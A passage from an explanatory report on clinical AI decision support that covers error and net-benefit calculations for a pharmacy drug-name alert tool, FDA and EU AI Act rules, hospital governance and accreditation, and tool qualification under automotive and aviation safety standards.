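False alarms can also cause errors directly. If pharmacists wrongly changed or stopped 1 in 100 of the correct orders that the tool flags, two patients would be affected and the total would return to 2.85, even though the tool has written nothing. A phone call to the prescriber would prevent most of these mistakes, but the junior pharmacists in Liu's study accepted a third of their model's false alarms.

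When a tool writes entries, the share of its wrong entries that pharmacists catch is critical. The assumed 80% holds only if they read those entries as carefully as they read orders before the tool arrived. If they read them like other unflagged orders and catch 60%, the tool can make only half as many mistakes before it does more harm than good.

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reached a similar result with a more general formula. If a clinician follows the AI with probability R, the AI is right with probability A, and the clinician alone is right with probability c, the expected error is

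R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − c)

A person using an AI can err by following its wrong advice or by overruling it and being wrong. Tajima simulated novices who rely heavily on the AI for complex tasks. The novices' own accuracy made little difference. Keeping their errors below 10% required an AI that was right 89% of the time if their own judgement was perfect, and 92% if their judgement was right only 60% of the time. Their ability to overturn wrong advice made a large difference. For a 20% error target, the required AI accuracy fell from 78% to 52% as they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

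In the simulation, experienced clinicians doing simple tasks overruled the AI so often that if their own judgement was right 70% of the time or less, no AI accuracy could bring errors below 10%. A hospital shouldn't use these percentages, because Tajima took the data on reliance from online workers predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and assumed the effects of experience and task complexity. But the formula shows why a hospital can't set one minimum AI accuracy for all its staff and tasks.

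### Net benefit

So far the count has treated the pharmacist's time as free. Net benefit puts a price on the false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's profit, with real cases found as the income, needless interventions as the expenditure, and an exchange rate between them:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

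Here n is the number of orders, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of a real error that justifies a closer review. A pharmacy with a threshold of 1% would accept 99 needless reviews to find one error. With a threshold of 5%, it would accept 19.

At a threshold of 1%, the 200 false alarms cancel out 200 × 1/99, or about 2, true positives. The net benefit is therefore (9 − 2) / 10,000, as good as finding seven mismatches per 10,000 with no false alarms. At 5%, the false alarms cancel out 200 × 1/19, or 10.5, true positives. The net benefit is then −1.5 per 10,000, so the tool is worse than having no alerts, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The net benefit changes sign at 4.3%, which is also the tool's positive predictive value. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that net benefit is positive exactly when the positive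 predictive value exceeds the threshold.

The answer therefore depends on who chooses the threshold p and how. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend reporting a measure such as net benefit for any medical prediction model, because statistical accuracy alone can't show whether a hospital should use it. They want doctors to base the threshold on medical consequences and suggest agreeing on a range. For a model that helps surgeons choose how extensively to operate on ovarian tumours, clinicians from several countries settled on 5% to 40%. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't tied to real harms and benefits.

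A pharmacy could choose a threshold based on review time. If each alert takes two minutes to review, a 1% threshold means spending up to 200 minutes to find one mismatch, and a 5% threshold means up to 40. The hypothetical tool needs about 46. Many hospitals would probably consider that reasonable for stopping a wrong drug, at least if they had enough pharmacists. Vickers and colleagues also account for the burden of running the tool. If a hospital would run a perfect tool on at most 5,000 orders to find one mismatch, it subtracts 1/5,000 from the net benefit. At the 1% threshold, that would reduce the net benefit from 7 to about 5 per 10,000.

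But this calculation counts all nine mismatches the tool flags as benefits, although pharmacists would have caught most of them anyway. The tool stops only 1.15 additional errors. If only those are counted, the net benefit at 1% is (1.15 − 2) / 10,000, which is negative, and it becomes positive only below about 0.6%. The pharmacy would do about 180 reviews, or six hours' work, for each additional error stopped. The alerts take about seven hours in all, which pharmacists might recover by spending three seconds less on each unflagged order. But that saving would come from the loss of vigilance already included in the calculation.

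### What the count leaves out

Both calculations treat all errors as equally serious. Galanter and colleagues did not formally assess the severity of the errors their alerts intercepted, though several involved high-risk drugs such as propofol and morphine. If a wrong entry does a third as much harm as a drug-name mismatch, the score for the tool that checks and writes is 0.85 + 2/3, or about 1.5, which is better than having no tool. If it does twice as much harm, the score is 4.85. A hospital that doesn't know what kinds of mistakes its tool makes can't tell which score applies.

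The tool may also change which patients are harmed. If it wrote 3 wrong entries per 10,000, the errors reaching patients would fall from 2 to 1.45, but 0.6 of those 1.45 errors would reach patients whose orders had been correct until the tool wrote them down. The wrong entries might also mostly affect people who take rare medicines, while everyone else benefits. A lower total is a good reason to use the tool, but it doesn't settle whether those patients have been treated fairly. To find out, the hospital would need to break the errors down by drug and patient group.

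The calculation also assumes that the tool's mistakes and the pharmacists' mistakes are unconnected. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) makes the related assumption that the person and the AI each reach a judgement without seeing the other's, but notes that this may not hold in many real deployments. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) focused on the correlation between human and machine failures in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a case study of people reading X-ray films for cancer with computer assistance. In the pharmacy, the mismatches the tool misses may also be hard for pharmacists to catch, such as hydralazine ordered by mistake for a patient who has high blood pressure. If pharmacists catch only 20% of such cases, 1.25 errors get through instead of 0.85.

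The effect is larger when one model writes the entries and another checks them. If the checker flags 90% of the writer's mistakes, the same share as for human mistakes, 0.85 of the 10 wrong entries get through. The total is then 1.7, which is better than having no tool. If the checker is wrong about the same things as the writer and flags none of the mistakes, pharmacists catch 60% of them unaided, and the total is 4.85.

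Evidence from other fields suggests taking seriously the possibility that AI models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Using more accurate models won't necessarily solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors overlapped more.

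Refusing a useful tool also does harm, though that harm goes unreported. The Singapore pharmacists who verify inpatient orders handle about 2.4 million a year. At the illustrative rates, a tool that only checks would stop about 280 wrong-drug errors a year at that volume. If a hospital delayed the tool for six months to run more tests, about 140 of those errors would get through, though most would do no lasting harm. The delay might be worth it if the tests showed that pharmacists act on only 80% of true alerts.

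### Present practice or something stricter?

The calculation used present practice as its baseline, so any total below 2 counted as an improvement. Many people would hold a machine to a stricter standard. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll of radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital, taken after an AI tool for grading knee arthritis misclassified its first patient there. The 44 people whose answers were counted would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. The tool had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, which was above the staff's limit for AI but similar to the performance of human readers, who had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases.

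This was an informal poll in one department, and the researchers excluded a 45th respondent who would have tolerated AI errors in 80% of cases. But the preference also appears outside Copenhagen. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by AI. In a survey of 3,086 people in Germany, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* found that respondents accepted even fewer errors from algorithms than they thought the algorithms made.

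The argument for comparing a tool with present practice is that present practice already harms patients. The wrong drug does a patient the same harm whether a person or a tool chose it. If the hospital rejects a tool that would let 0.85 errors through because it had hoped for 0.5, it keeps the 2 it has now. Lenskjold and colleagues add that AI doesn't tire and could relieve understaffed departments, and ask whether slightly lower accuracy might sometimes be acceptable. That argument is strongest for low-risk tasks like theirs, and it holds only if the staff time saved goes to patients who need it more.

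The case for a stricter standard rests partly on how machines fail. Two of the Swedish women said an AI's mistakes could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist would miss only a few cancers in a day. Lenskjold and colleagues also note that most approved medical AI is locked, so it can't learn from its mistakes as a new colleague would. A hospital also knows less about a new tool than about its current practice. If the estimate is 0.85 but the true figure could easily be 2.5, approving the tool puts patients' safety at risk.

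These are good reasons to demand a safety margin, but they don't show that an error matters more because software made it. The margin should shrink as the hospital gathers evidence. It should be larger for a tool that writes entries than for one that only checks them, because the first can introduce the same mistake into thousands of correct orders.

Current practice can also be too low a standard. Pharmacists who catch 80% of mismatches when rushed might catch 90% with more time, and the tool's advantage would almost disappear. A hospital that compares the tool only with its current, understaffed pharmacy will miss this. It could also compare the tool with other uses of the same money, such as hiring another pharmacist or buying the rule-based diagnosis alerts that hospitals in Illinois and New York have already tried, and require the tool to do better.

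## Which clinical uses do regulators and hospitals permit, and on what conditions?

A developer may need a regulator's permission before selling a tool, even if a hospital's error count favours it. In the United States, some clinical software doesn't need permission, so the hospital may be the first organisation outside the company to test it.

### The four American criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took certain clinical decision support out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exemption. The guidance itself isn't binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all of them:

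- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
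- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the data a tool uses. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA says there is a continuum between single results and patterns. In its examples, a tool that suggests intravenous fluids from daily blood chemistry results can be exempt, but a tool that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings can't.

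Exempt software must also leave the decision to the professional, a term that covers pharmacists and nurses as well as doctors. The software may inform or influence their judgement, but not replace or direct it. Software that advises patients or their carers isn't exempt.

The FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, so that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For each patient, the software should show the facts behind the recommendation and which data are missing. Developers may choose another approach if it also allows this review.

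### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still holds that a specific treatment output or directive goes beyond supporting a professional. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", which means it doesn't plan to enforce the device rules. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

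Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules without a new law. The guidance also gives no general test for when only one option is appropriate. It comes closest in an example about diagnosis, where software may give a single answer if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The developer will usually make that judgement first, and has a commercial reason to find that its tool qualifies.

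Lawyers disagree about how the FDA's new guidance treats time pressure and automation bias. The 2022 version considered both in deciding whether software merely supported a professional's decision, but the new version drops them from that criterion. JD Supra's legal alert *“Deregulation” on the Menu* took this to mean that the FDA was "walking back these factors" and allowing more uses without regulation. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* concluded instead that software for time-critical decisions remains a device, and that automation bias is a reason to insist on independent review.

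The FDA's text supports Arnall Golden Gregory on the practical outcome. Under the criterion on independent review, the agency says that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails because the professional probably won't have time to review its basis. Software must meet all four criteria, so an emergency alarm still fails even if time pressure counts under only one of them. The 29 January reissue deleted a leftover mention of time-critical decisions to match the 6 January changes, but kept the discussion of independent review.

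Law firms also differed on how much the new guidance matters overall. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) described a "more hands-off approach" that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the statutory criteria haven't changed but a developer whose tool gives one answer now has a way to avoid review.

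### An alert, a dose and an alarm

The table applies the criteria to three tools. The FDA lists the sepsis alarm as a device. The other two results are inferences from the FDA's examples.

| Criterion | Drug-name alert | Dose recommender | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met if it uses single test results | Met only if it uses single results |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met | Met only if it uses single results |
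| Supports professional judgement | Met | Doubtful if it gives only one dose | Not met |
| Allows independent review | Depends on what the alert shows | Depends on the explanation and the urgency | Not met |
| Likely status | Exempt | Exempt, unenforced or regulated | Regulated device |

The drug-name alert closely resembles functions that the FDA already treats as exempt, such as notifications that prevent medication errors and warnings that a patient with asthma shouldn't take certain beta blockers. For the woman with the rash, the alert could show the approved use of hydralazine, the diagnoses on her record, and a link to the current label. A pharmacist could review these in a few seconds. An alert that showed only "possible wrong drug" probably wouldn't be exempt, because the pharmacist couldn't review the basis for it.

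A language model doing the same job is harder to classify. If it flags hydralazine based on its training data, a pharmacist can't trace the flag to a source. The FDA oversees software that generates a diagnosis from information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources", and the same reasoning would seem to cover a model's unsourced claim about a drug. A developer would have a better claim to the exemption if the model worked from the official label and quoted the relevant passage, though the pharmacist would still need to know when the model had misinterpreted it.

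Small design choices could change how the FDA regulates a dose recommender. A tool that lists the doses on the approved label for a patient's level of kidney function is probably exempt. If it gives one dose because no other would be appropriate, the FDA probably won't enforce the device rules. If it gives one dose where a pharmacist could reasonably choose among several, it is giving a specific treatment output and remains a device. The FDA also considers urgency, and it treats software as a device if it reads a patient's blood level of digoxin, a heart drug, and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk of poisoning.

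The sepsis alarm is a device even if it uses only information in the medical record, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Nurses and doctors have little time to question an urgent alarm, so there is a strong case for testing it before sale. Without such a test, hospitals may install software that works poorly, as many did with the sepsis model that missed most cases.

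None of these categories helps a tool that approves orders or renews prescriptions on its own, because it replaces the professional's judgement.

### Can a professional really review the basis?

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, said that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the Act and held back new products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Supporters of a lighter approach also argue that if only one antibiotic suits a patient, a rule that rewards software for showing a list would encourage developers to add worse choices. They add that pharmacists have long consulted textbooks and databases without the FDA approving each one, and that when approval is slow, errors the tool would have caught are missed in the meantime.

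The objection is that the exemption depends on a review that may never happen. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the guidance, accepts that clinicians should understand a recommendation but warns that "explanation quality will vary, automation bias is real". The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, but a pharmacist with a long queue of routine orders may have no more time. If a recommendation rests on three clinical studies, the Singapore pharmacists could not read them in the 24 seconds or so they have for each order.

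People may not check the basis for a recommendation even when they have access to it. Lyell's medical students did not always use a drug reference that was one click away. The FDA tells developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant facts first, which should help. But it says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, and the statutory criterion concerns what the software is intended to let professionals do, not how often they catch its mistakes.

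This objection is much stronger for some tools than for others. A drug-name alert is based on two short facts, which a pharmacist can compare almost at once. The evidence behind a ranked list of cancer drugs drawn from a database of trials could take hours to examine. In the FDA's examples, such a list can be exempt if the developer provides the full study reports and short summaries of their strength, and if users are expected to have enough time to assess them. A fairer condition would be a timed test in which professionals use the tool at their normal pace and must find planted errors. That would keep the exemption for tools that people can check in practice and cost far less than a full device application.

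### When medical software is high-risk in Europe

In the European Union (EU), the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. In practice, this covers devices of roughly Class IIa and above, according to a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. It does not cover simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves.

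Taylor Wessing gives clinical decision support as an example of software that usually needs outside assessment. The same drug-name alert could therefore be exempt in the United States and high-risk in the EU. A clear explanation can take software out of FDA regulation, but under the AI Act, developers of high-risk software must provide for human oversight, and good oversight doesn't remove their other duties.

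The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the definition of high-risk AI by narrowing what counts as a safety component. The term now means a part whose intended purpose, as its developer determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component that only assists users or makes a service more efficient doesn't count. AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump still could. The change matters less for software that is itself the medical device, because it can be high-risk without being a safety component.

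### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, and developers can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

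Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections. Wrong advice still misled Lyell's students after they had been warned, and the Pakistani doctors after they had taken a course. The article would help the woman with the rash more by requiring a screen that helps the pharmacist interpret the alert. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could document all the required measures without showing that they work. Still, the duty to make oversight effective gives a regulator grounds to ask for evidence that they do.

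The European Commission's *Article 26* sets duties for organizations that deploy high-risk AI systems, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time per order, though the article doesn't say so. The hospital must monitor the system and, if it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and representative. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. As an employer, it must also inform affected staff and their representatives before using the system at work.

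Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act helps make decisions about them. The duty doesn't cover software that is high-risk solely as a medical device, so deployers might not have to tell a patient whose order passed through the drug-name tool.

The Act had required all developers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, so they must now take measures to support their staff in developing that knowledge. Article 26 still requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be competent and trained.

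### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

Hospitals and developers have more time to prepare than the Act first allowed. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many high-risk duties were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. According to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the same two dates apply to deployers, so a hospital's duties for most high-risk medical software begin in August 2028.

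The EU said it delayed the requirements because the technical standards that would tell developers how to comply weren't ready, and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess products. Developers of medical software must still follow the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. But a hospital that buys software in 2026 can't assume that the developer has already met the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act.

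In March 2026, members of the European Parliament were considering an amendment that would have moved medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Industry wanted a single route to approval through the device regulations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expressed disappointment that the political agreement of 7 May kept medical devices in Section A while exempting industrial AI.

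The dispute is partly about whether the requirements would still apply after the move. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, says in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that moving devices to Section B would have transferred the AI Act's requirements into the device regulations, leaving developers with the same obligations. That would answer the campaigners' main objection only if the transfer was complete and prompt. The move could still happen. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission has separately proposed it as part of a revision of the device regulations. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

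### A proposal reaches the hospital

A hospital needs its own procedure whether or not a regulator has examined the tool. In the United States, the best-known advice is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. Its seven elements cover governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training. It applies to administrative tools as well as clinical ones, but it doesn't direct how developers build tools or validate that any of them works.

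Suppose an American hospital's pharmacy department proposes the drug-name tool. A useful proposal would give the current rate of drug-name mismatches so that the hospital can later tell whether the tool helped. Under the Joint Commission's guidance, a formal governance group oversees the tool's selection and use. This can be an existing committee, but it should include someone with technical expertise. The hospital's board should also receive regular updates on AI use and its results.

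The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) wants pharmacists involved from this stage. The policy it adopted in 2024 calls for organisations to write standards and procedures for AI in pharmacy and to involve pharmacy staff in decisions, implementation and continuing evaluation (ASHP, 2024). *ASHP statement on artificial intelligence in pharmacy* (Bastow, Greszler and colleagues, 2025) expanded this position. According to HCN's summary for clinicians, *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*, the statement calls for pharmacists to lead the design and validation of AI tools, not merely use them. Apart from professional interest, a good reason for this is that a pharmacist is more likely than a software specialist to know that the hospital's problem lists are often out of date, which would make the drug-name tool raise many false alarms.

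Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, which biases it looked for and in which patients, and whether it will test or adjust the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. Tests done only on adults, for example, give the hospital little evidence of how the tool will perform on children. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest recording the vendor's answers on a model card, a standard summary of what a tool is for and where it performs badly.

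### Testing on the hospital's own orders

The hospital could first run the tool with its alerts hidden from pharmacists. Suppose the hospital adds 50 fictional mismatches to a test set and the tool flags 45, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 78% to 97%). Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier for pharmacists' behaviour, a tool that only checks reduces errors if it flags more than about 57% of mismatches, so this result would be well above the threshold. If the tool also flags 20 of 1,000 ordinary orders, the hospital can expect alerts on roughly 1% to 3% of its orders and can estimate the extra work.

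A background test can't show whether pharmacists will act on enough of the true alerts for the tool to help. The next step would be a supervised trial on one or two wards, where pharmacists see the alerts and someone counts how many true ones they dismiss. At one real mismatch per thousand orders, a hospital with 500 orders a day would see one every two days, which is too few for this count, so it would also have to plant some safely during the trial.

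Only 37% of health systems report being ready to validate AI tools, according to HCN's summary. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that in the United States it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. The FDA's exemption makes local testing more important but provides no money or staff for it. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals use vendors and other outside help for monitoring. This is sensible for a small hospital, though a vendor that tests its own product has a reason to be lenient.

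### Approval, training and review

If the trial goes well, the committee still has to decide which uses to approve. For the drug-name tool, it might permit alerts on adult inpatient orders but not on the children's ward or in the emergency department. It might allow only pharmacists to dismiss alerts and forbid the software to cancel or write orders. These limits follow from what the hospital has tested, and they stop the vendor from widening the tool's role through an update. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up clear channels for learning about model changes, since an update may require an unplanned performance check.

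Their guidance recommends role-specific training before staff use a tool, covering its limits and where to find its documentation. For example, a pharmacist should learn that the tool raises no alert when a wrong drug fits another diagnosis on the record. Staff could practise on planted errors, so that the hospital can check which errors they catch as well as whether they attended. The guidance also recommends that hospitals have a way to tell patients about AI tools and, when appropriate, to notify them if AI directly affects their care.

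After launch, the hospital should check tools more often the closer they are to clinical decisions and the more harm they could do. The drug-name tool might need monthly checks, while software that drafts meeting notes might need only a yearly check. The guidance doesn't set a schedule or specify how far a tool's performance can fall before the hospital should stop using it. A committee could set that limit when it approves the tool, for instance by agreeing to switch off the alerts if the tool flags fewer than 70% of planted mismatches. Agreeing on a figure is easier before the department depends on the tool.

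### What accreditation proves

The guidance is voluntary. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* reports that the Joint Commission has since launched a certification based on it, which is also voluntary. According to National Law Review, the guidance will probably influence future accreditation, so hospitals may feel some pressure to follow it anyway.

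URAC, a non-profit accreditor of health organisations, offers a separate programme for both users and developers of AI. Griffin (2026) lists its standards in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*, a presentation to American state legislators. To be accredited, an organisation that uses AI must have a management plan and evaluate it every year, test and monitor tools in its own setting, and verify that they suit its patients. It must also train staff in each tool's intended use and results, and disclose how it uses AI. Developers must test tools before deployment, deal with false findings and changes in performance over time, and disclose their tools' limits. The programme is voluntary, although American states sometimes refer to accreditation in their laws.

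URAC states on its own website that accreditation affirms conformance with its process and governance standards but "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness". Griffin's slides therefore claim too much when they say that accreditation helps hospitals demonstrate that their AI tools "are safe, ethical and effective". The slides also describe regulation as setting the standard for safety and accreditation as setting the standard for quality. But the FDA does not check the safety of exempt decision support before sale, so a hospital can't treat accreditation as an addition to an FDA safety check.

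Accreditation can still help a buyer avoid developers that have no plan for handling false findings. HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks* reports that URAC gave its first AI accreditations to three companies, Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, and describes the programme as assessing how organisations manage AI in daily work as well as their code. A hospital that bought the drug-name tool from an accredited developer would have more reason to expect an honest account of the tool's limits, but it would still need to run the 50 planted mismatches on its own system.

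## How does engineering decide which tools to trust and who signs the work?

Engineers had to decide when to trust software long before language models existed. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can introduce a fault into a car's braking software that was not in the source code. The car and aircraft industries address this through tool qualification, the evidence required before an engineer may rely on a tool's output without checking all of it. Engineers who design buildings or water systems rely on a different safeguard, the seal of a licensed professional.

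### How car engineers rate a tool

ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Under this standard, a team rates each software tool by how the team uses it in its own project, and qualifies the tool only if the rating requires qualification.

The rating starts with tool impact, which Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch reduce to two questions in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*. Could a tool failure put a safety-related fault into the product? Could it lead the team to miss a fault already there? The team may record no impact (TI1) only if both answers are no. Any other answer means TI2.

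The team then estimates how likely it is to prevent or notice the tool's errors, which the standard calls tool error detection. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* lists three grades, which are high confidence (TD1), medium confidence (TD2) and everything else (TD3). A team that doesn't know how often it would notice an error must therefore use TD3. Impact and detection together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

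| Tool impact | Confidence that the team will prevent or notice errors | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TI1) | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Possible (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Possible (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Needed |
| Possible (TI2) | Low or unknown (TD3) | TCL3 | Needed |

A higher number means the tool needs more evidence. The amount also depends on how dangerous a failure of the finished part would be. The evidence may include extensive tests of the tool.

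Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of Zip, which compresses files. If engineers use it to package software for release, it could corrupt a file that ends up in the car, so it has an impact. But they can unpack the archive and compare every file with the original. That comparison would very probably reveal any corruption, so they needn't qualify Zip.

The same reasoning can benefit an entire project. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools used to develop car software. With the checks already in place, 11 tools needed qualification. The team then added checks that took little effort, such as having someone read a log of the compiler settings used in each run. After that, only one tool needed qualification. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Four of the five researchers worked for Validas, which had developed the software for this kind of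 analysis, so they had an interest in showing that it is worthwhile. Their estimate of the savings also assumes that qualifying a tool takes ten days. But the fall from 11 tools to one shows how much a tool's rating depends on the surrounding process.

### Aircraft software and the checks a tool replaces

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C for onboard software and DO-330 for qualifying the tools that help produce it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes an acceptable way to satisfy the agency using these standards, though not the only way.

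DO-178C grades airborne software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level D, where the effects would be minor. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on this grade and on what the tool does. Here, unlike in ISO 26262, 1 is the most demanding level. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* sets out the combinations:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
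|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates one check, and its result justifies cutting other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates one check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row covers a tool whose result lets the team do less elsewhere. A program used only to confirm that code follows the company's coding rules needs TQL-5. If the team also uses clean results to justify skipping some tests of a level A system, the program needs TQL-4. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that aviation relies on several successive filters to catch errors, so using a tool to justify removing one requires more confidence in the tool. At TQL-4, someone must describe all the tool's functions and verify that it performs them as described.

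The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) lists 76 objectives that a TQL-1 tool must meet and 14 for a TQL-5 tool. The forum, a user group for the aviation standards, says most tools are TQL-5. Its example of a TQL-1 tool is a program that turns diagrams into source code for a level A system, when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams.

Aviation, unlike the car industry, sets a tool's qualification level without regard to whether a later step would catch its errors, as Slotosch and colleagues point out. But according to the forum, a tool needs no qualification at all if the team independently verifies its output. Compilers usually avoid qualification this way, because aircraft makers test the finished software thoroughly. In practice, a car engineer can get some credit for a fairly good check (TD2), while an aircraft engineer has to either verify the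 output or qualify the tool.

### An AI coding assistant in the ISO table

Suppose an AI assistant writes a function that must reject engine speeds below 800 or above 6,000 revolutions per minute, but it sets the lower limit at 600. The code is tidy and compiles, and the comment above it states the requirement correctly. This is a confident error, and the assistant has tool impact because its code goes into the car.

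If the developer skims the function and accepts it, there is little reason to expect anyone to notice the 600. Detection is then rated TD3, and the assistant needs qualification at TCL3. Suppose instead that a colleague writes tests at 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001 from the requirement, without seeing the code. The test at 799 fails because the function accepts a value it should reject. If the team tests every function this way, and also runs established analysis software to find faults that such tests miss, it can argue for TD1, in which case the assistant needs no qualification.

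| How the team uses the assistant | Impact | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes code, and the developer skims it | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| It writes both the code and the tests | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| It writes code, a colleague writes the tests, and other software analyses the code | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| It reviews code in place of a colleague | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

These ratings are judgements, and an assessor could dispute them. When the assistant writes its own tests, it may repeat the mistaken 600 in them, and the function will then pass. Slotosch and colleagues warn of the same problem with ordinary tools. Two compilers used to check each other may contain the same bought-in component and fail together.

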